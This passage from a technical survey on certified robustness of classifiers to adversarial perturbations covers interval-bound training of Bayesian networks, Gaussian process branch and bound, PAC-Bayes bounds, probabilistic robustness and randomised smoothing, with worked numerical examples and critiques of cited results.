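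For example, suppose the attacker can move the mean of a bell curve anywhere between 0 and 1, and its standard deviation is at most 0.5. The interval from −0.98 to 1.98 then contains at least 95% of every curve the attacker can produce. The guarantee covers every input the attacker can choose, but the output may still exceed the error bound up to 5% of the time. Here δ is a failure rate in use, and an attacker who can try repeatedly will eventually benefit from it.

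### Training for certifiability

Interval bounds are usually too loose for networks that weren't trained with them in mind. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, build the bounds into Bayesian training. They replace the ordinary likelihood of a training example with

$$\lambda\,p(y\mid x,\theta)+(1-\lambda)\min_{x'\in A_\varepsilon(x)}p(y\mid x',\theta),$$

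with λ = 0.25 in their experiments. Three quarters of the score therefore depends on the worst permitted alteration. Since nobody can compute that minimum exactly for a large network, they use the lower bound from interval propagation instead. The bound is differentiable, so the method works with both HMC and variational inference.

A certificate requires a lower bound on the minimum probability that the model assigns to the correct label under any allowed perturbation. PGD gives only an upper bound on this minimum because it may miss the worst perturbation, so training can raise that upper bound without raising the minimum. Raising a lower bound always raises the probability that the defender can guarantee.

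On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the certified accuracy after ordinary Bayesian training was 0%. Networks trained with PGD kept about 80% accuracy under PGD, but their certified accuracy was still 0%, so their true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between 0% and about 80%. Training with interval bounds gave similar accuracy under PGD and certified up to 75% of the test digits, which leaves a much narrower range.

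Wicker and colleagues certified up to 73% of Fashion-MNIST images at the same radius. On CIFAR-10 they certified up to 50%, but at a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the one usually tested, and accuracy on clean images was only around 60%. They describe the certified figure as comparable to the best results for ordinary networks at the time, so the Bayesian version doesn't seem to have added any robustness.

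They call the modified likelihood a well-defined probability, but this is doubtful because its values for the different labels need not add up to 1. The robust posterior of Arce and colleagues had the same problem. This doesn't affect the certificates, because the defender computes them for the trained networks.

The 2023 paper cites a more drastic approach for BNN controllers, which removes all unsafe weights from the posterior so that every remaining network is safe.

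### Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes avoid the problem of covering the weights, because they have none. At each input x', a Gaussian process classifier with two labels has a score with mean μ(x') and variance v(x'), and both have explicit formulas. It then turns the score into a probability, for example by

$$p(y=1\mid x')=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x')}{\sqrt{1+v(x')}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. Suppose that over all permitted inputs μ is at least 0.5 and v is at most 3. The probability of label 1 is then at least Φ(0.5/2), or about 60%, so the verdict can't change.

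The true minimum may be higher, because the lowest mean and the highest variance may occur at different inputs. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, close this gap with a method called branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the probability over the whole region of permitted inputs.
2. Evaluate the classifier at a promising input in the region. The true minimum can't be higher than this value.
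3. If the two numbers are too far apart, split the region in half along one dimension and repeat for each half.
4. Discard any part whose lower bound is already above the smallest value found.

The two bounds provably come within any chosen tolerance of each other after finitely many steps, and they remain valid if the defender stops early. With the interval method for BNNs, however, the bounds can remain loose no matter how many boxes the defender samples.

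The computation is finite but can be very large. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019), an earlier version of this work, reports that in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the attacker can change. Halving a region once along each of ten dimensions gives 1,024 parts, and doing so for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image would give about $10^{236}$. The experiments therefore used an artificial two-dimensional dataset, a spam dataset, and selected features of images from two or three MNIST or Fashion-MNIST categories.

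Exact Gaussian process classification is intractable, so these certificates also apply to an approximate posterior. Patanè and colleagues compared two approximations on four datasets and found that expectation propagation gave more robust classifiers than the Laplace approximation. They suggest that robustness improves as the posterior becomes more accurate. Their comparison is better evidence than one based on attacks, because a weak attack can't distort it. But it is weak evidence about deep networks, for which Feng and colleagues found no marked benefit from HMC.

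### PAC-Bayes bounds for unseen data

A certified accuracy of 75% describes a particular set of test images. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the expected loss on inputs that the defender hasn't seen. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let r(θ) be the average loss on n training examples and R(θ) the expected loss on new ones. The defender fixes a prior p(θ) before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of training data,

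$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[R(\theta)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[r(\theta)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p)+\log(1/\beta)}{n}+V$$

for every distribution ρ over the parameters. The middle term penalises distributions that moved far from the prior to fit the data. V depends on how much the loss varies from one example to another.

If the loss in this formula is the loss under the worst permitted attack, the bound limits worst-case loss on new data. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* applies this to linear models, where the worst attack has an explicit formula. The result covers both the ordinary and the robust posterior, and the attack radius used in training can differ from the one at test time.

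For d features, prior variance v, noise variance σ², true coefficients θ* and inputs with a mean squared length of m, the last term is

$$V=\frac{c\,(d-1)+1+m\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2/\sigma^2}{1-c},\qquad c=\frac{2v\,(m+\varepsilon^2)}{\sigma^2}.$$

V doesn't contain n, so it doesn't shrink as the defender collects more data. With five features, v = 0.01, σ² = 1/9, ‖θ*‖² = 0.5, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, V is about 7.6. A model with the true coefficients would have an average loss under attack of about 0.5, so the bound is more than ten times too high even with unlimited data. The paper acknowledges that its bounds may appear conservative.

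The result also requires c to be below 1, which forces the prior to be narrow. V depends on the true coefficients and the noise, which a defender doesn't know. The result assumes that the data follow a linear model with normally distributed noise, and that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, apart from the permitted alterations. The guarantee doesn't cover a spammer who starts writing a different kind of message or an attacker who poisons the training data.

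The robust posterior did better than its bound. With a radius of 0.1, its average loss under attack was lower than the ordinary posterior's on each of seven real datasets. The reductions were small, for example from 1.254 to 1.218 on a dataset about the age of shellfish. On five of the seven, its loss on clean data was slightly higher.

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, use a PAC-Bayes bound to guide the adversarial training of deep networks. The bound applies to a single trained network, and the Bayesian part is a proof technique that adds random noise to the weights to determine how much the output changes. Earlier proofs assumed independent noise in every weight, but Jin and colleagues allow correlations. Their bound contains the term −ln det R for each layer, where R is the correlation matrix. For two weights, this term is zero if they are uncorrelated and −ln(1 − 0.81), or about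 1.66, if their correlation is 0.9.

Other terms in the bound also grow with correlation, so for a given network it is smallest when the noise is uncorrelated, which is the case the earlier proofs had already covered. What the new version adds is a quantity to reduce during training. Computing it directly is impractical, since for a layer with 1,000 units the matrix behind it has about $10^{12}$ entries. Jin and colleagues simplify it in several steps:

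- They replace the determinant and the other matrix terms with the sum of the squared entries of R, which tends to move with them.
- They estimate R from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights.
- They split the curvature into two smaller matrices and keep only the one that describes how the layer's inputs vary together.

They add the resulting penalty, computed on both clean and attacked inputs, to the adversarial training loss. They report that it improved robustness on its own and combined with other training methods, across several datasets and network types.

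The penalty doesn't provide a certificate. The theorem states how the bound scales but omits constant factors, so it gives no numerical bound for any particular network. The bound also depends on the training error under the worst permitted attack, which PGD can only bound from below.

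## Random noise: guarantees for most perturbations and for all of them

Bounding a network's outputs over all permitted inputs gets harder as the network grows. Studying robustness with random noise is easier because it only requires running the classifier many times. Random-perturbation robustness is the probability that the classifier's output stays the same when noise is added to the input. Randomised smoothing instead classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and a theorem gives a radius within which no alteration can change the result.

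### A boundary at distance 0.5

Suppose a linear classifier sorts 784-pixel images, the size of MNIST digits, into two categories. An image x lies a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from the boundary. We add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel.

The noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, more than five times the distance to the boundary, yet it almost never changes the classification. Only the component in the direction of the boundary matters, because the rest of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary. This component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation 0.1. To cross the boundary, it must exceed 0.5, or five standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 10 million.

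An attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that affects the classifier's output, so a change slightly longer than 0.5 is enough. If all the weights have the same size, this shifts each pixel by 0.018, far less than the noise typically shifts it.

### How often a verdict survives

For an input x with correct label y, random-perturbation robustness is

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\eta}\big[f(x+\eta)=y\big],$$

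where the noise η comes from a stated distribution, often confined to a stated radius. In the example it is about 0.9999997. One minus this number is the expected risk on x under an attacker model that ignores the classifier.

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary for systems that nobody is attacking. Safety engineers usually set an acceptable failure rate instead of requiring zero, for example by limiting the probability that a nuclear plant's shutdown system fails when needed. They can use the probability that a classifier withstands random noise in such calculations, but not a list of adversarial examples.

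It also takes less computation to estimate. The assessor runs the classifier on noisy copies and counts the errors, and the number of copies needed for a given precision doesn't depend on how many pixels or weights there are. Very rare errors are harder to measure this way, since a million noisy copies of x in the example would usually produce none. The first estimator, from 2019, therefore breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It might estimate how often noise gets a fifth of the way to the boundary, then how often noise that has got that far reaches two fifths, and so on, then multiply the results.

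Zhao associates this measure with safety and worst-case robustness with security. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend its use in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* to unsophisticated attackers who try random noise. In the example, such an attacker would need about 3.5 million tries on average. Optimised black-box attacks need far fewer queries, so few attackers have a reason to rely on random noise.

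### Training on noise and training on attacks

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods across 229 networks and seven datasets. The table shows results for one network design on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a strong set of attacks. The last two columns give the share of verdicts that stay the same under uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel value.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Survives noise, 0.03 | Survives noise, 0.12 |
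|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

AT-PR, a hybrid that Zhao had proposed, trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors instead of the one with the highest loss. Each pass through the data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for training on noise.

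Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also improves robustness to noise as a side effect, while training on noise barely helps against strong attacks. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods for noise.

But the last two columns leave out every image that the network misclassifies without noise. Multiplying them by clean accuracy gives the share of all images classified correctly both with and without noise. At a noise level of 0.03, this share is 93.3% after training on uniform noise, 92.6% after ordinary training and only 83.5% after PGD training. At 0.12, PGD training reaches 79.5% and training on Gaussian noise reaches 79.6%. This improvement comes with lower clean accuracy. When there is no attacker, training on noise looks like the better choice.

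Zhang and colleagues defend excluding misclassified images by arguing that resisting noise while being wrong isn't meaningful robustness. That is a good reason to score such images zero, as a paper they cite recommends, but leaving them out rewards a network for getting difficult images wrong.

### Noise of unknown shape

A survival rate depends on the noise distribution, which an assessor rarely knows. Wang and colleagues therefore take the lowest survival rate over a whole set P of distributions confined to the radius:

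$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x)=\inf_{\omega\in P}\;\Pr_{\eta\sim\omega}\big[f(x+\eta)=y\big]$$

They prove that this quantity lies between worst-case robustness and the survival rate under any single distribution in the set P. The quantity equals worst-case robustness if P contains every distribution, including those that always produce the same alteration.

To estimate it, they train a small network to output a mixture of bell curves for each image. They draw coarse perturbations from the mixture, enlarge them to the size of the image and limit them to the radius. Training adjusts the mixture so that these perturbations cause as many errors as possible. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 16/255, one classifier kept 95% to 97% of its correct predictions under three standard kinds of noise, 76.3% under the learned noise and 0% under AutoAttack.

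The learned figure shows that some noise distribution is at least this harmful, but it isn't a lower bound on the survival rate, although Wang and colleagues call it conservative. A search for a minimum can stop too early, just as PGD can miss the worst alteration, and their own results show that this happened. The survival rate was 73.3% when the noise distribution had to be the same for every image, and 84.2% when it could depend on the image's features. A distribution that may depend on the image can also ignore it, so the true minimum in the second case can't be above 73.3%, and the search must have missed it by at least 10.9 percentage points.

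### Proving a survival rate

Verification methods try to prove that a survival rate exceeds a threshold. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses the fact that each unit in many networks outputs either zero or its own input. Once every unit is fixed as "off" or "on", the network is linear, and it is easy to calculate the probability that a linear function of Gaussian noise is positive. The method splits one unit at a time into its two cases, bounds the probability in each case and adds up the bounds. It stops when the total lower bound reaches the threshold or the total upper bound falls below it.

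Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method always ends with the right answer, but it can take a very long time. With a threshold of 95% and a limit of two minutes, the better version of the method settled every MNIST case for a network with two layers of 256 units. It settled 57% of cases for ten layers of 1,024 units, and 33% for the largest convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

To save time, they estimated the method's internal probabilities by sampling, so the answers hold with confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases instead of with certainty. This removes much of the method's advantage, because running the network itself on a few thousand noisy copies of the input would give an answer with similar confidence for a network of any size, unless the true rate is very close to 95%.

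Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes instead of splitting the units, and try to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The proven boxes give lower and upper bounds on the survival rate, as boxes of weights did for BNNs. The method always divides the most probable undecided box next and places the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs.

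Li and colleagues tested this on small control networks, where splitting inputs makes sense. In Wang and Tsiotras's comparison, an earlier method of that type settled 92% of cases for a collision-avoidance system with five inputs, while their two versions settled about 48%. On an MNIST benchmark with 784 inputs, the earlier method settled 19% of cases and the better of their two versions settled all of them.

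Even a proof of a 95% survival rate gives little protection against an attacker. The linear classifier in the example would reach that rate with its boundary only 0.16 from the image.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier g from an existing one, f. It returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr_{\eta}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

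Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same label to every input within a Euclidean distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

from x. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With two labels, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius is simply $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

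In the 784-pixel example, f gives the correct label to all but 3 in 10 million noisy copies, so $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 5 and the radius is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The crossing rate under random noise therefore also gives a guarantee against every change shorter than 0.5. Smoothing has only measured this classifier's distance to the boundary and hasn't made it any safer, because the vote of a linear classifier always agrees with the classifier itself.

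The vote adds protection when f isn't linear. Suppose f is a neural network with the same crossing rate at x, but it misclassifies a tiny region 0.01 away. The noise almost never lands in that region, so random-perturbation robustness is still 0.9999997, although an attacker can fool f with a change of 0.01. The vote, g, is still safe up to 0.5. The survival rate of f therefore guarantees a radius for g but not for f itself.

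The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or even a random procedure. This generality is its main advantage over the interval methods for BNNs.

### Why the radius holds

Suppose there are two labels and an attacker moves the input by δ, so that the noisy copies are centred on x + δ instead of x. To find how many votes the correct label can lose, we consider all classifiers that give it a share $p_A$ of the votes at x and find the one for which it loses the most.

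That classifier makes its errors where noisy copies become much more common after the shift. At a point z, the density after the shift divided by the density before it is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which grows the further z lies in the direction of δ. The errors should therefore fill everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Since they have probability $1-p_A$ before the shift, that boundary is at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from x. After the shift it is closer by ‖δ‖, so the correct label keeps a share of at least

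$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is more than half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The worst classifier is thus linear, which is why the radius in the example is exact. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. For a particular classifier, the true radius may still be much larger. Suppose f errs only on images more than 3.16 away from x. The crossing rate is again about 3 in 10 million and the certified radius is again 0.5, but the vote holds up to a distance of about 1.5.

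A defender sees x' and not x, but can apply the theorem around x'. If the certified radius there is at least as large as any change the attacker could have made, the clean input would have received the same label. The certificate doesn't show that the label is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly with a radius of at least a stated size.

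### Sampling error

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely label, then 100,000 new ones to calculate a 99.9% confidence lower bound on its probability. A certificate therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

The number of copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the bound on $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, where α is the permitted probability of error. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, so the certified radius in the example is at most 0.38, although the true radius is 0.5. Certifying 0.45 would take at least 2 million copies.

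*LipNeXt* (2026), which extends certificates free of sampling error to networks with a billion parameters, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that each image needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network. The point about computation is fair, but the error rate seems less of a problem. The defender can cut α to one in a million, and the radius in the example drops only from 0.38 to 0.36. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy depended little on α.

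A small sample of noisy copies makes the certificate more conservative. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 copies, and accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap probably arose because the attack was weak, having been designed against a different model. Accuracy stayed above the certified level even though the attack could change every feature by ε and the certificate covered only a total Euclidean change of ε.

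Classifying an input takes fewer noisy copies than certifying a radius for it. But Cohen and colleagues' procedure declines to answer if the vote is too close, and an attacker can cause this with a change smaller than the certified radius. In the example, a change of 0.49 leaves the correct label with 54% of the vote. The procedure would then decline about 99% of the time with 100 copies, but would almost always give the right answer with 10,000.

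### Accuracy and the choice of noise

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share, but it obscures the image. Ordinary networks aren't trained on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they needed four times as much noise and certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%.

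Later methods use a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives ImageNet results for a 2023 version of this approach and for its own method, which chooses the noise level for each image.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
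| Diffusion denoising, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise level chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Since 2019, certified accuracy has risen from 49% to 64% at a radius of 0.5 and from 37% to 52% at a radius of 1.0. The zero in the first row comes from sampling, because 10,000 copies with σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.6.

Choosing the noise level for each image gives one system that works at both small and large radii, but a defender who knows the attacker's radius in advance does better with a fixed level. In every column of the table, the best fixed level outperforms the per-image choice.

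On CIFAR-10, the best fixed level certified 57% at a radius of 0.5, well below the smoothed diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues.

These radii are still small. On an ImageNet photograph, a Euclidean distance of 1.0 allows a complete change to one pixel or a change of 8/255 to 1,000 pixels. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a standard-sized photograph, each value can shift by only 0.66/255, about a sixth of the radius in the DiffPure tests.

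### Smoothing as Bayesian inference

Randomised smoothing looks like a device for producing proofs, but Arce and colleagues showed in 2025 that it is also a special case of the prediction-time rule, which averages the classifier's predictions over the possible originals of x'. They make three assumptions:

- The classifier has a single parameter value, the most probable one.
- Every possible input is equally likely beforehand, so p(x) is constant.
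- The attacker adds Gaussian noise, so p(x'|x) is a bell curve centred on x with standard deviation σ per pixel.

Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(x\mid x')\;\propto\;p(x'\mid x)\,p(x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x'-x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The formula stays the same if x and x' change places, so the possible originals form a bell curve centred on x'. The prediction-time rule becomes

$$p(y\mid x')=\mathbb E_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[p(y\mid x'+\eta,\theta)\big],$$

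which is a smoothed classifier. It averages probabilities where Cohen and colleagues count votes, but the radius still holds. Later work that they cite shows that if h(x) is the Gaussian average of any quantity between 0 and 1, a change of length ‖δ‖ moves $\Phi^{-1}(h)$ by at most ‖δ‖/σ.

The certificate does not depend on the second and third assumptions, which are unrealistic as beliefs about images and attackers. A constant p(x) makes a photograph no more likely than a screen of static, and no competent attacker adds random noise. The proof uses only how an average over Gaussian noise changes when its centre moves, so it holds however x' was chosen. Even an attacker who knows the network, the noise level and the theorem can't change the label with an alteration shorter than R.

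The same calculation therefore has two separate justifications. It would minimise expected loss if the three assumptions were true, and its output does not change within the radius whether or not they are.

The certificate also holds without the first assumption. Since f can be a random procedure, the defender can average over a posterior of networks, as long as how much each network counts in the average doesn't depend on x'. A BNN's averaged prediction can therefore be certified without any intervals for its weights.

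A certificate for the most probable label doesn't automatically cover decisions with unequal losses. Suppose the example is a spam filter that should block a message only if the probability of spam exceeds 91%. The message starts at 99.99997%, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is 5, and a perturbation δ lowers $\Phi^{-1}$ by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The filter still blocks the message as long as $\Phi^{-1}$ stays above 1.34, the value for 91%. The decision to block is therefore safe for perturbations up to 0.1 × (5 − 1.34) = 0.37, which is smaller than the 0.5 certified for the label.

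### Informative priors

A flat prior wastes what the defender knows about clean inputs. With an informative prior, the possible originals follow

$$p(x\mid x')\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x'-x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)p(x),$$

and this distribution can change its shape as x' moves. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts smoothing in a general form that explains why this matters. A guarantee needs a limit on the distance between the two distributions that the defender averages over, one before the alteration and one after it. With a flat prior, that distance depends only on ‖δ‖/σ. An informative prior can make it far larger.

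Suppose the defender believes that only two clean images exist, a and b. They have different labels, are equally likely and lie 3 apart. An observed image lies on the line between them, 0.05 from the midpoint on the side of a. With σ = 0.1, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a is

$$\frac{3\times0.05}{0.1^2}=15,$$

which is a probability of about 99.99997%. The smoothing formula would turn this into a radius of 0.5. In fact, any shift of more than 0.05 towards b changes the verdict.

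The defender no longer has a proof of security here, but the classifier may still be secure. An attacker who starts from the clean image a still has to move it by 1.5, three times the distance in the original example. A correct prior can help a great deal, but we can no longer use the smoothing theorem to tell how much.

Some informative priors preserve the certificate. Suppose p(x) is a single bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation s per pixel, and let λ = s²/(s² + σ²). The possible originals then form a bell curve centred on λx' with standard deviation √λ σ. Moving x' by δ moves the centre by only λδ, so $\Phi^{-1}$ of the averaged probability changes by at most √λ‖δ‖/σ, a smaller bound than with a flat prior. The bound can fail when the prior has separate peaks, and real data such as handwritten digits surely have many. Arce and colleagues used stored training images as their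 prior on MNIST, which puts a peak at each image, so the smoothing theorem gives their rule no certificate.

Sun and colleagues faced a similar problem when they let the noise level depend on the image, because the averaging distribution could then change within the certified ball. They prove that the certificate holds if the noise level is constant inside the ball. To ensure that it is, they choose the level with a second smoothed network and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities add up.

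A defender can also keep an informative prior by first adding Gaussian noise to x' and then letting f use any knowledge of clean images to interpret each noisy copy before the vote. Denoising with a diffusion model works this way, and the theorem still applies because it allows any f. DiffPure also works this way, so a majority vote over many runs of it would have a certificate too. But certification takes a lot of computation. Even with a single denoising step per copy, certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies took Sun and colleagues 14 seconds for standard smoothing and 23 seconds for their own method.
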